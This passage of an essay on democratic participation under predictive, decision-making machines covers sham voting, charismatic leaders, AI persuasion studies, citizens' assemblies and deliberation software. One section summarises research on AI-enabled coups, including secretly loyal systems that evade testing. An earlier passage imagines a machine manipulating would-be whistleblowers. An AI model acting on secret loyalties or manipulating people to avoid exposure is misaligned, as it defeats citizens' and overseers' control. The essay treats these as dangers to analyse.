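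East Germany offers some support for this. For about forty years its parliament, the Volkskammer, approved almost everything the ruling party put before it. In March 1990 the country held its first free parliamentary election. The new Volkskammer debated and passed laws in earnest, and that August it voted to join West Germany. The empty institution had proved usable, but most of its members were new, so little of their skill could have come from the decades of unanimous votes.

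A deeper difficulty for the defence is that citizens can take over from a failing machine only if they know that it governs and can notice the failure. Citizens under the illusion that they already govern would blame the machine's mistakes on their own choices or on the politicians they elected. They might respond by voting for a different party, which would change nothing. Citizens who knew that their votes had no effect would know to suspect the machine, but they might not take the practice very seriously, which is also a problem for the formation view.

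Unlike a three-year-old who helps a parent bake, citizens are adults. The parent also expects the child to take over the baking one day, whereas a government that considered the machine permanently wiser would never expect that of its citizens.

### Secrets about who governs

One objection is that deceiving people is wrong. A defender can reply that governments keep many secrets and that some of them save lives. But troop movements are secret under a law that everyone can read, and citizens can debate how much secrecy that law should allow. Citizens cannot debate whether their participation should be only for show if nobody tells them that it is.

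In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that a just society's basic institutions must follow principles that everyone can know and publicly accept. This publicity requirement allows a government to withhold particular facts for reasons it could defend in public, but it rules out a constitution that works only as long as people misunderstand it. A society would violate the requirement if it told citizens that their votes decide who governs when in fact a machine decides and voting serves to keep people calm.

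The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the same idea, calling it "Government House" utilitarianism after the residences of British colonial governors. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, accepted in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an act might be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, and added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Williams thought this was the outlook of a colonial elite that understands the real reasons for its rules and manages a population that does not. If voting were kept up for show while machines made the decisions, the elite would be the ministers and engineers who knew what happened to the ballots.

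Some utilitarians still agree with Sidgwick. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2010 that secrecy can sometimes make an act right. This is easier to accept for a single act than for a system of government, because the people who benefit from a permanent secret also decide whether it is still justified. Nobody outside that group could tell them that the machine had started to judge badly, or that citizens had become able to handle the truth.

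The secret would also have to last. If the chance of exposure is 5% a year, the secret has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving for twenty years. Exposure would probably do more damage than an ordinary bad decision. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) summarises research in which the fairness of a procedure affected people's opinion of the institution more than the fairness of the result did. So even citizens who had liked all the machine's laws might turn against the system when they learned how it worked.

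At East Germany's local elections in May 1989, church and civic groups watched the counting at many polling stations and found far more votes against the official list than the authorities admitted. The government claimed 98.85% support. Hardly anyone had believed such figures before, but now the regime's opponents had proof of fraud in an election meant to display its support. People gathered in Berlin on the seventh of each month to protest against it. Other causes, including a failing economy and changes in Moscow, did more to bring the regime down.

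A machine capable of complete prediction might avoid such exposure by forecasting who was likely to discover the secret and arranging to distract, hire or discredit them. That weakens the argument from instability, but only by making the illusion much less benign, since the government would have to manipulate anyone who took participation seriously enough to investigate it.

### Illusion and open ceremony

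A ritual can continue without anyone lying about it. British bills still need royal assent to become law, although no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708, and teaching this openly does not damage the system. A town governed by a machine could similarly hold an annual vote that everyone knew had no effect, to express gratitude or disapproval, or simply to meet the neighbours. The vote would become deceptive if the government let residents believe it decided something.

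The three tests of meaningful participation give different results for the two, although neither passes them all.

| Test | Deceptive illusion | Open ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Effect: the act can change the result | Fails, but citizens think it passes | Fails, as everyone knows |
| Authorship: the citizen formed the judgment | May pass, though she is wrong about what her act does | Passes if she can choose what to express |
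| Contestability: people can challenge and undo the result | Fails, because nobody knows what to challenge | Passes only if citizens have some other way to overrule the machine |

Sham participation is cruellest in letting people believe they are helping to make the decision. A woman who spends three weekends comparing the candidates has formed her judgment as well as any voter could, but her vote does not affect the result. The more conscientious she is, the more time she loses to the pretence, time she might have spent with her family or on a residents' group that could change something. If the vote were openly ceremonial, she would know what it was worth and could decide how much effort to put in.

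Openness does not give citizens any control over the machine. A state could honestly announce that votes no longer count and refuse ever to change this, which would satisfy the demand for publicity but leave citizens powerless. Royal assent is harmless because British voters have another way to change their government. An empty vote in the machine's town would be equally harmless if residents also had a working way to overrule the machine, and they would participate meaningfully through that power rather than through the vote.

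People may also forget that a ceremony is symbolic, even if this was never a secret. Bagehot thought that most of his fellow citizens believed the queen governed, and that they would be alarmed to learn how close they were to electing their rulers. Nobody had hidden the facts, and he published them himself in a magazine and then in a book. Similarly, a town's first residents could know that their annual vote was symbolic, but their grandchildren could take it for a real election, especially if officials found the mistake convenient and did not correct it.

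## Rule by charismatic humans

Elections could also continue to decide who governs, but depend on the candidates' personal appeal. If all the candidates rely on the same machine's knowledge and judgment, voters may pick whoever they most want to believe in.

### Authority that rests on belief

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Max Weber (1922) distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's right to command them. A tax inspector has legal authority, because rules give her certain powers and people obey her only within those limits. A hereditary chief has traditional authority, because people regard custom as sacred. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's exceptional holiness, heroism or character. Weber took the word "charisma" from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace.

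Weber called leaders charismatic if their followers believed they had exceptional qualities, whether or not they did, so he applied the term to saints, war heroes and possible swindlers. Followers give their recognition freely, but the leader treats it as a duty and blames anyone who withholds it. If the leader brings them no benefit for long enough, the authority will probably disappear. Chinese emperors had to do public penance after defeats, droughts and floods, and sometimes abdicate.

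Charismatic rule is also hard to organise. In its pure form, the leader has disciples instead of trained officials, pays no salaries and decides each case afresh. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* contrasts this with bureaucracy, which follows rules that anyone can analyse. In a passage quoted in *Charisma, Routinization of*, Weber writes that a charismatic movement can last only if its authority becomes traditional, rational or a mixture of both. A leader's children may inherit his standing, or it may pass to an office. Swatos, in an encyclopedia of religion, cites ordained priests, whose acts people consider sacred whatever the priests' morals.

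*Reviving Metapersonal Charisma in Max Weber* (Barisione, 2023) argues that, for Weber, charisma often depended as much on a match between a position, a public expectation and a situation as on the personal quality most people now mean by the word. A drought creates a demand for magicians and an enemy attack creates one for warlords, but the same people might attract no followers in a year without such a crisis.

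### Leaders to control the officials

Weber wanted charismatic leaders in government because he feared that the bureaucracy would be all-powerful without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he thought genuine self-rule by the people impossible, which left a choice between democracy with leaders and democracy without them. Politicians who had competed openly for votes might be strong enough to control the bureaucracy. He therefore wanted a president with a direct popular mandate, though he wrote in a newspaper article of February 1919 that a president who tampered with the laws should always see "gallows and rope" before him.

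Germany's new constitution did provide for a directly elected president. In January 1933 Paul von Hindenburg, whom voters had elected twice, appointed Adolf Hitler as chancellor. Critics have accused Weber of helping prepare the way for dictatorship. Barisione replies that Weber neither foresaw nor wanted an authoritarian outcome, and that he placed his leaders within a system of parliament and mass parties. Weber also hoped citizens would learn to identify leaders in local associations, such as choral societies and bowling clubs. Even so, a president with a personal mandate can claim to speak for the people against parliament, and it is hard to design a mandate that only well-intentioned presidents can use.

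Weber's argument seems to apply to machines too. Software that drafts laws and runs ministries would be a more capable bureaucracy, and would presumably need a strong elected leader to control it. But Weber's politicians, unlike his officials, were supposed to choose the ends. If the machine judges ends better than the leader does, overruling it will usually make things worse, but a leader who never does so controls nothing. The leader can still watch for failures and be held responsible for them by citizens. Neither job requires charisma, and a suspicious person without it might do both better.

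### Why appeal might decide elections

Voters could end up choosing by charisma even if nobody thinks it makes a better ruler. Suppose they give competence four times as much weight as charisma. Ada scores 8 out of 10 for competence and 3 for charisma, while Bruno scores 5 and 9. Ada wins by 7.0 (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3) to 5.8 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9). If both promise to follow the same machine, voters might give each 9 for competence. Bruno then wins by 9.0 to 7.8, although voters give charisma no more weight than before.

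Some evidence supports this mechanism. In 2015 the management scholars Philippe Jacquart and John Antonakis reported that in American presidential elections, a candidate's charisma mattered more when the economic record was ambiguous than when it was clearly good or bad. If machines made every government perform equally well, voters could no longer use performance to distinguish between leaders, and charisma might count for more.

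But candidates would still differ in honesty and in whose interests they served. Voters might reasonably ask whether Bruno would follow the machine when its advice cost him money, and they could look to his past behaviour for an answer. Trustworthiness is a personal quality, but a candidate can have it without charisma, and vice versa. The argument works only if voters cannot tell who is trustworthy, or think that the machine makes trustworthiness unimportant.

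Voters may also need a hero less if machines govern well. If a drought creates demand for magicians, a government that prevents water shortages should reduce that demand. But according to Zadeh, in *The Secret History And Strange Future Of Charisma*, Weber thought people would crave charisma more as the world became more rational. Both effects could be real, and it is hard to say which would be stronger because no country has yet been governed well enough to test them.

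A capable machine could also prevent the failures that are the main check on a charismatic leader. A president who alone could see the machine's forecasts might announce a flood or a shortage weeks ahead and seem to be a prophet. The machine's good decisions would keep his followers prosperous, so he would never have to do public penance for their hardship, as some emperors did. He could not easily take the credit if everyone knew that the machine had made the forecasts and the decisions, so a leader who wants devotion has a motive to hide how much the machine does.

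### Faces on the ballot

Personal appeal already has some influence on elections. In a 2005 study in *Science*, the psychologist Alexander Todorov and his colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of rival candidates for the US Congress and asked which looked more competent. They excluded answers about candidates whom the participants recognised. The candidate who looked more competent had won 71.6% of the Senate races and 66.8% of the House races, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

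Later studies found much the same. In 2007 Charles Ballew and Todorov showed that a tenth of a second was long enough to form these impressions. Judgments they collected before the 2006 elections correctly predicted 68.6% of governor's races and 72.4% of Senate races. In 2009 Antonakis and Olaf Dalgas asked Swiss children to choose a captain for an imaginary voyage from pairs of candidates in French parliamentary elections. The children picked the real winner about 71% of the time.

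These results do not show that faces decide seven elections in ten. Parties may run better-looking candidates in races they think they can win, so a better face could accompany victory without causing it. Matthew Atkinson, Ryan Enos and Seth Hill found signs of this in 2009. After accounting for how competitive each race was, they found that a better face gained a Senate challenger about four percentage points among independent voters and one to three among voters loyal to a party. The challenger's face would not have changed the winner in any of the 99 Senate elections they studied.

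An effect of that size could grow if voters had less other information to use. Gabriel Lenz and Chappell Lawson found in 2011 that appealing looks helped candidates most among people who knew little about politics and watched a lot of television. But the effect could also shrink, because Todorov's participants were judging competence. If voters use faces as a rough guide to competence, they would no longer have that reason to do so once a machine supplied the competence. They may still be swayed by faces, though, since people form these impressions in a tenth of a second.

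### Speeches that make people work harder

Antonakis has tried to identify what charismatic people do when they speak. Zadeh describes the 12 techniques Antonakis lists. Nine are verbal, such as metaphors, contrasts and rhetorical questions, and three are non-verbal, such as gestures and facial expressions. Antonakis thinks anyone can learn them.

The best test is an experiment that Antonakis published with Giovanna d'Adda, Roberto Weber and Christian Zehnder in 2022. They hired temporary workers and had an actor give some of them a standard speech and others a speech with more charismatic techniques. Workers who heard the charismatic speech produced about 17% more, roughly the same output as workers offered high financial incentives. In the team's laboratory games, charismatic speeches raised players' contributions to a common fund by up to 19%, but the effect depended on the social setting.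 Antonakis also took part in a 2023 study of American governors during the Covid-19 pandemic, which found that people stayed at home more after governors gave more charismatic speeches. That study examined real politics, but it is weaker evidence of cause because nobody assigned the speeches at random.

A machine's excellent plan may achieve little if nobody wants to carry it out, so a leader who can get people to work harder or contribute more to a common project is useful. This is perhaps the best argument for having charismatic leaders in a country with a wise machine. But this job is different from ruling, because leaders could inspire people to follow policies without having the power to change them, as a popular athlete might persuade people to get vaccinated.

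It is doubtful that the 12 techniques amount to charisma in Weber's sense. Antonakis's team trained a program on almost 100 TED talks to score speeches on their use of the techniques. Zadeh reports that it gave Malcolm X's "The Ballot or the Bullet" a very high score of 350 but rated Donald Trump's speeches as average, which millions of his supporters would dispute. He also mentions a Canadian religious leader with thousands of followers whose sermons consisted of long silences. If charisma lies in followers' recognition, as *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues, a transcript contains only part of it.

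### The people's will and the right answer

A charismatic leader with a capable machine could combine the populist and technocratic attacks on party government. Under party government, parties offer rival programmes, voters choose between them, and the winners answer for the results at the next election. *Will vs. Reason* (Caramani 2017) compares what populists and technocrats would put in its place. Populists want a leader to carry out the will of the people directly, while technocrats want experts to work out what is best for society and do it. Each side usually despises the other, but both assume that society has a single general interest and that somebody can identify it without parties to mediate or an opposition to object.

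Complete prediction of behaviour seems to offer populists a full record of what the people want, and machine judgment of values offers technocrats the right answer. A president with both could claim to need neither parties nor parliament. Politicians made similar claims before they had such machines. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of *Technopopulism* describes a new political logic in which leaders such as Tony Blair and Emmanuel Macron could supposedly realise the popular will and turn it efficiently into policy.

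Perfect predictions would undermine a populist leader's claim to have found a single popular will. The same accurate record of preferences can give different winners under different voting rules, as with the pool, the clinic and the library, so the leader would have to hide either the data or the choice of rule. The technocrat's claim is harder to dismiss if the machine does judge better. But citizens who disagree with its judgment would still need a way to organise and argue their case, and parties provide one.

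Caramani also distinguishes delegates, who carry out voters' instructions, from trustees, who use their own judgment. Voters choose trustees for their competence and because they trust them. A machine that predicts voters' instructions makes delegates unnecessary, and one that judges better than trustees makes their competence unnecessary. Trust is then the only reason left to choose a trustee, which might help charismatic candidates but might also help honest ones.

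Citizens also want different things from a ruler. *People Haven’t Had Enough of Experts*, a study of nine European democracies, identified separate groups of citizens with technocratic, populist and party-democratic attitudes. The technocratic group might be content with the machine, and the party-democratic group with parties that argued about it. A charismatic leader would probably win over the populist group most easily.

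### Citizens who watch

Some theorists think democracy should make good use of its leaders, since citizens spend so little time deciding anything. The political scientist Jeffrey Green took this view in *The Eyes of the People* (2010). Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, quotes him as saying that most citizens most of the time are "spectators who relate to politics with their eyes". He wanted to give people power as spectators. His standard is candour, which requires leaders to appear in public on occasions they do not control, such as hostile press conferences and public inquiries. Citizens who watch a minister struggle with an unexpected question learn something she would have preferred to hide, and the prospect of such questioning may make her behave better.

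This kind of democracy could exist alongside a machine that made most of the decisions, since spectators were never meant to decide. It also suits charismatic leaders, whose authority depends on an audience. Biba (2017) agrees with Green that spectatorship is important, but criticises him for tying it so closely to plebiscitary rule, in which the people's main role is to accept or reject a leader. Litvin, in *This Hearing Should Be Flipped*, objects that new media change audiences in ways that undermine their supposed power. For example, a senator can lose her temper at a hearing to get a ten-second clip, and the people who share it may admire her for being unscripted.

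Complete prediction would be worse for candour. Before a press conference, a minister's aides could forecast every question and test a thousand answers on digital twins of the audience. She would appear to answer spontaneously while reciting the answer that had tested best. Reporters with an equally good model might still find a question that had no good answer. If the government alone had the model, citizens would mistake a rehearsed performance for real questioning.

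Even when leaders are perfectly candid, spectators can do little about what they see. If they learn that their president is a bully, they may have to wait three years for an election. Green's proposal is therefore a useful addition to voting but a poor substitute for it.

### Needed and dangerous

Recent writers on charisma tend to doubt that democracies can do without it. The historian David Bell argued in *Men on Horseback* (2020) that modern charismatic leadership developed alongside modern democracy in the revolutions of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. People who no longer obeyed a king out of habit needed other reasons to follow a leader. Barisione warns that leaders who seek legitimacy mainly through charisma can upset the balance between liberal democracy, populism and authoritarianism, because the crises and hopes that produce charisma also favour populists.

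The anthropologist William Mazzarella, whom Zadeh interviewed, thinks that the two sides of charisma are inseparable. An inspiring teacher and an abusive guru both get people to yield to them, and one can turn into the other. The political scientist Cedric Robinson held, more hopefully, that charismatic leaders are really subordinate to their followers, because they lose their appeal unless they do what their followers want. If he was right, charismatic rule would be an unusual form of participation. But followers have this control only if they can leave and they notice when the leader stops serving them.

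Erica Edwards, a scholar of African American literature, argues that stories about great Black leaders, from Frederick Douglass to Martin Luther King Jr., have obscured the work of the ordinary women, men and children who did much of the organising. A country that waits for a leader to believe in may neglect the associations that could restrain him, including the ones Weber relied on to produce good leaders.

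### Whether a machine can have charisma

Machines are already very persuasive, yet the fear of charismatic rule assumes that only humans can be charismatic. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

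Persuading people is different from having charisma. A canvasser who gets someone to give £10 to a hospital has used reasons to change what that person does once, whereas a charismatic leader's followers will do the next thing he asks without hearing any reasons. An earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published by Hackenburg and others in *Science* in 2025, suggests that chatbots work mostly as the canvasser does. They persuaded people largely by supplying a great many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. To test a machine for charisma, researchers would have to find out whether people it had persuaded would follow it on a new question without an argument.

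Weber wrote of charisma as a quality of an individual personality, but if it depends on how followers regard the leader, a machine could be charismatic once enough people treated it as exceptional. If it always predicted floods correctly, for example, followers could take this as proof of its powers, as they would a prophet's miracles. Zadeh cites research in which people who had formed long friendships with the chatbot Replika described it as part of themselves or as a mirror. He also interviewed Björn Schuller, a computer scientist working on charismatic AI, who expects machines to become better at charisma than people because they never get tired and can control their words and tone of voice at the same time.

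More recent AI candidates have done no better at the polls than SAM, Leader Lars and AI Mayor. In Britain's 2024 general election, "AI Steve" stood for parliament in Brighton and received 179 votes. The businessman Steve Endacott, whose name was on the ballot, would have taken the seat and voted as the system's users directed. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, the same year and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. OpenAI cut off his access to the model behind VIC because he had broken the company's rules on political use, and he lost the election.

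A small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, tried something closer to Weber's account of succession. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had come second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, largely on his personal appeal, but the party won no seats in 2025 and he left. In September 2025 it announced that an AI would become leader, with a doctoral student as its human assistant. Machines can also help charismatic people reach an audience. In December 2023, millions of people watched a speech that supporters of Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan had made from a text he wrote in jail, using a computer-generated copy of his voice.

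### The people behind the minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving a machine a political persona. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant with the face of a woman in traditional dress, as a minister. He promised that it would make public procurement free of corruption, since software cannot take bribes. The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so the "minister" was under his authority. In January 2026 The New York Times reported that the state agency behind Diella was under investigation over claims that officials had manipulated contracts. The agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest but had not been charged at the time.

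The accusations are against the agency's staff and may prove false, so they do not show that Diella made any corrupt decision. But they illustrate why a machine's incorruptibility is not enough. A persona that seems above politics may lead citizens to look less closely at the people who write its instructions and choose its data. Miller's campaign had a similar weakness, because a company that no voter in Cheyenne had elected could switch off his candidate.

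A human leader who controls a capable machine is a more serious danger. Weber observed that rulers normally need a staff, and that neither pay nor affection keeps a staff loyal enough unless its members also believe in the ruler's right to command. He thought some rulers could be secure enough to drop all pretence of legitimacy towards their subjects, but even they had to give their guards and officials some reason to obey. Rulers' need for a loyal staff has given many people a chance to resist. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can leak or delay an unlawful order.

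Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize or keep power without persuading many people to help. They worry especially about systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that testers fail to detect, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models. Their argument depends on other people failing to notice in time and on machines becoming able to replace a state's staff, a stronger condition than being able to predict votes or judge policies.

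If those conditions held, charisma might matter only for gaining power. A candidate would need followers to win office and get control of the machines. After that, he could lose his followers' devotion and stay in power, because the machines would obey him whether or not anyone believed in him. Unlike Weber's emperor, he would not have to fear losing power after a drought. People who fear charismatic rulers may therefore be worrying about the wrong stage, since followers can still bring down a leader who needs their belief.

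### A ruler or a figurehead

Electing a charismatic leader does better on the three tests of meaningful participation than voting for show. The election has an effect because it decides who holds power, although a voter who picks Bruno for his charm has little say over how he uses that power. Authorship is doubtful. A voter can form her own judgment of a person, and many people judge character more confidently than tax policy, but if Bruno's team has used a model of her to find the words that would move her, the judgment is partly theirs. Contestability is weakest, because a leader who believes voters have a duty to recognise him has no reason to accept that they may withdraw their recognition. Contestability then depends on whether courts, parliament and the next election can remove him anyway.

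Rule by a charismatic human and participation for show, where machines decide everything, can't both hold for the same decision, because the leader either can change the machine's answer or is a figurehead. But a government makes thousands of decisions and can mix the two. A president who follows the machine on 97 decisions out of 100 still rules the country if the three he reserves for himself are who commands the police, who counts the votes and who may inspect the machine. The machine's 97 decisions help to keep the country content.

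The two outcomes can also support each other. When elections settle few policies, a contest between vivid personalities will hold people's interest better than one between identical programmes. The winner can then take credit for the machine's good results, which strengthens his followers' belief in him. Citizens could not easily tell a ruler from a figurehead, because both would announce the policies that the machine recommended. They would find out only if the leader disagreed with a recommendation and somebody let them see the disagreement.

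## Institutions that could keep participation real

If citizens only choose who holds office, a government can more easily stage participation for show or turn elections into contests of charisma. A society might avoid both by letting citizens decide particular questions and undo decisions that turn out badly. There are at least five ways to do this. No country has tried any of them alongside a machine that predicts everyone's choices and judges better than people, so the evidence comes from weaker technology and older institutions.

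### Predicted votes as drafts

One compromise is to treat a predicted vote as a draft. Before a local referendum, the town could use each resident's digital twin to fill in a ballot and send it to her. She could confirm or change it, and if she did neither, she would abstain. This would save her time on minor questions, and nobody could cast a vote in her name without her approval.

The danger is that people tend to accept a choice somebody has already made for them. In a 2003 study in *Science*, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Some read that residents were donors by default, others that they were not, and both groups could confirm or change this with a click. A third group had no default. The share who agreed to donate was 82% when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was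 the default, and 79% when there was no default.

A draft ballot might have a similar effect, because confirming it takes one tap and changing it takes some thought. Suppose the twins correctly predict the votes of 850 of 1,000 residents, and 600 residents confirm their drafts without reading them. About 90 of those 600 will cast a vote they would not have chosen. If all 90 errors favour the same side in a two-way vote, they will change the margin by 180 votes.

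The confirmed ballots would also make the twins look more accurate than they are. If the other 400 residents correct every error, they will confirm 340 drafts, bringing the total confirmed to 940. The council could then claim 94% accuracy and propose to stop asking for confirmation.

A city could check whether pre-filled ballots change how people vote by sending blank ballots to a random tenth of its residents. If 58% of the residents with blank ballots chose a new clinic and only 49% of the others did, the pre-filled ballots had probably changed people's votes, and the city could hold the vote again with blank ballots for everyone.

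Confirmed drafts pass the test of effect, because a vote counts only if the citizen confirms it. They also pass the test of contestability if residents can demand a fresh vote. They are weakest on authorship, which depends on whether the citizen would have noticed a wrong draft. This weakness hardly matters in a vote on the colour of park benches, but a blank ballot would be safer for a vote on closing a hospital.

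### Assemblies chosen by lot

A country can ask a small assembly of people to study an issue closely, rather than asking everyone to make a little effort. Officials draw names at random and adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence, question experts, discuss the issue for several weekends and vote. If the assembly has binding power, its decision becomes law or goes straight to a referendum, and politicians cannot block it. Charismatic politicians would have less influence over such decisions, because the members do not owe their seats to them.

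Most citizens' assemblies only advise. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, which had 99 citizens and a judge as chair, recommended legalising abortion. The government called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

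Some assemblies have had more power. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia proposed a new voting system, which went directly to a referendum. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote but needed 60% to pass. In the Polish city of Gdańsk, the mayor promised to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of an assembly supported.

These cases suggest that ordinary people can handle difficult questions, and that governments may ignore their advice if they are free to. They do not show how an assembly would treat a machine with more knowledge than its expert witnesses. Members might adopt the machine's recommendation without assessing it. To test for this, organisers could plant flaws in a few recommendations, warn members that they had done so, and count how many flaws the members caught. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the scans of real bags.

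The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to binding assemblies because everybody else has to defer to them blindly. The members may have changed their minds for good reasons, but other citizens did not hear the discussion and may still disagree. In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont connects this criticism with her rejection of "expertocratic shortcuts", which leave decisions to people who supposedly know better. Her objection would also apply to leaving decisions to a wise machine.

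Most people would never serve in an assembly. If a country with 40 million adults held 20 assemblies of 150 people each year, it would need 3,000 members a year. Over 60 years, fewer than one adult in 200 would get a turn, even if nobody served twice. Members would have far more effect than ordinary voters and would form their judgments with unusual care, but other citizens would have neither effect nor authorship. A right to force a referendum would give them some of both and let them contest the assembly's decisions. Swiss citizens can already force a referendum on a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.

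### Software that helps citizens agree

Software could let many more people take part in a discussion. On the online platform Polis, people post short statements and vote on one another's. They cannot reply, which removes one way for quarrels to start, and they can gain support only by writing something that other people accept. Polis groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that attract support from different groups.

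Volunteers and officials in Taiwan used Polis in vTaiwan, a process for discussing new policies. In 2015 they used it to discuss Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. Supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on several points, including that drivers should have proper insurance, and the government drew on these when it wrote new rules. By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, of which about 80% had led to some government action, according to its organisers. But the government did not have to follow the results, and nobody knows what it would have done without them.

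The Habermas Machine uses language models to find common ground in a group and write it as a statement. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public deliberation. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts statements for the group, and another predicts how much each member would agree with each draft. The members rank the most promising drafts, criticise the winner in writing, and then rank revised versions.

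Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to move closer together. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population.

The system still needs a rule for combining members' predicted preferences into one choice. An early version chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, which can leave one member very dissatisfied. The developers reported that a rule favouring the least satisfied member gave similar results, but this may not hold for more divisive questions.

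In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine reduces deliberation to private input. Participants work alone and only write an opinion, rank drafts, write a criticism and rank again. They never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees. The process also has to end with a statement, so a group cannot conclude that its members have irreconcilable positions. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions, and the developers removed those they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive answers. Palomo Hernández accepts that other groups could choose their own questions.

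The criticism about private input is persuasive, although participants learned something about one another's views from the drafts and often changed their own. Someone who reads that "some residents are concerned about flooding" cannot ask which fields flooded or how often. Giving the group the statement at the start of a meeting, instead of treating it as the conclusion, could fix this. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people compromise more readily face to face. They also warn that a statement may win broad approval because it is vague, and that participants in such experiments have little at stake.

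Polis and the Habermas Machine pass the test of effect only if somebody has to act on the result. They do better on authorship than predicted votes do, because people supply their own opinions and judge the drafts, even if a model writes the final words. The results are only partly contestable, since anyone can check a count of votes on Polis but participants cannot check why a language model included one concern and left out another.

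### AI outside formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali advise keeping language models to informal public debate, and a country could make this a rule. It might forbid officials from using models to write laws, count votes or decide cases. Citizens could still use them to inform themselves and get advice on dealing with the government. Models could also reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism.

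Some evidence suggests that such help works. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Language models could presumably also persuade people to adopt false beliefs.

Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded in 2025 by the software engineer Takahiro Anno, let people discuss its policies with a chatbot and suggest changes. This gave it far more detailed opinions than a few staff could have collected. The party won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026. It did much better than the AI candidates, perhaps partly because it offered voters human politicians who used AI and would answer for the results.

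But this way of listening leaves out people who would never open a party's chatbot, and they may be the ones politicians already hear from least. Ten thousand requests for better childcare software are not a mandate if the parents who most need childcare never sent one. This approach also has the weakness that Palomo Hernández found in the Habermas Machine, since each person talks to software instead of someone who disagrees. And the party decides which suggestions to adopt.

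The main objection to a rule keeping AI out of formal decisions is that a model can influence them before the formal procedure begins. If most voters ask the same assistant about the candidates, a small bias in its answers could matter more than a few dishonest vote-counters. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a legislator can ask a chatbot for an outline and then type the bill herself.

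Citizens would affect results just as they do in ordinary elections, and they could contest them through recounts and courts. Whether their votes were their own would depend on whether the assistants informed their judgment or steered it.

### Hall's political superintelligence

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, would bring AI much further into government. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he proposes a research programme for tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. He does not expect intelligence to remove conflicts of values.

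The programme has three layers. The information layer would make voters and governments better informed. The representation layer would give each citizen an AI delegate that could watch council meetings, claim benefits, file comments and recommend votes. The governance layer would set rules for the companies that own the technology, possibly through a constitutional convention of companies, researchers, governments and civil society.

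Hall reports problems with every layer. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read its website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. AI delegates that did repetitive work began to express different political views. In another experiment, a model's advice on shareholder votes matched that of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal could reverse the advice. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing else.

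Hall regards these as design problems and wants researchers to work on them where failures do little harm, such as in shareholder votes and school board meetings. Ownership may be harder to fix. If a citizen asked her delegate to file a complaint against the company that runs it, she couldn't be sure it was serving her and not the company. Hall wants delegates to have something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that would expose violations. To get companies to give up power, he suggests that each could promise to accept outside control once its competitors do. He discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and two other companies.

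The programme could strengthen participation or replace it, depending on what the delegates do. A delegate that reads 40 school board agendas and tells a parent about the one decision that affects her daughter makes it easier for her to take part. If it also casts her vote, it participates in her place. Hall's own findings are a good reason to start with delegates that only inform people.

### Decisions reserved for people

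A country could reserve some subjects for people instead of keeping AI out of every formal decision. These might include declaring war, changing the constitution, controlling the police and inspecting the AI itself. They should probably also include choosing the values that AI systems follow, because those values affect every decision left to AI. Dai supports this approach by arguing that people should view AI as the outcome of a political process and not as a moral agent. On that view, citizens should ask who chose a system's values and whether they had the right to.

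In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri works out how a country might make this choice. He starts from Anthropic's method for training Claude, which rewards the model for following a written "constitution" of principles. He argues that publishing the principles makes AI easier to scrutinise, but that a private company has no authority to choose them for everyone else. He proposes that the public write a constitution that all the most powerful models in a country must follow, including privately owned ones.

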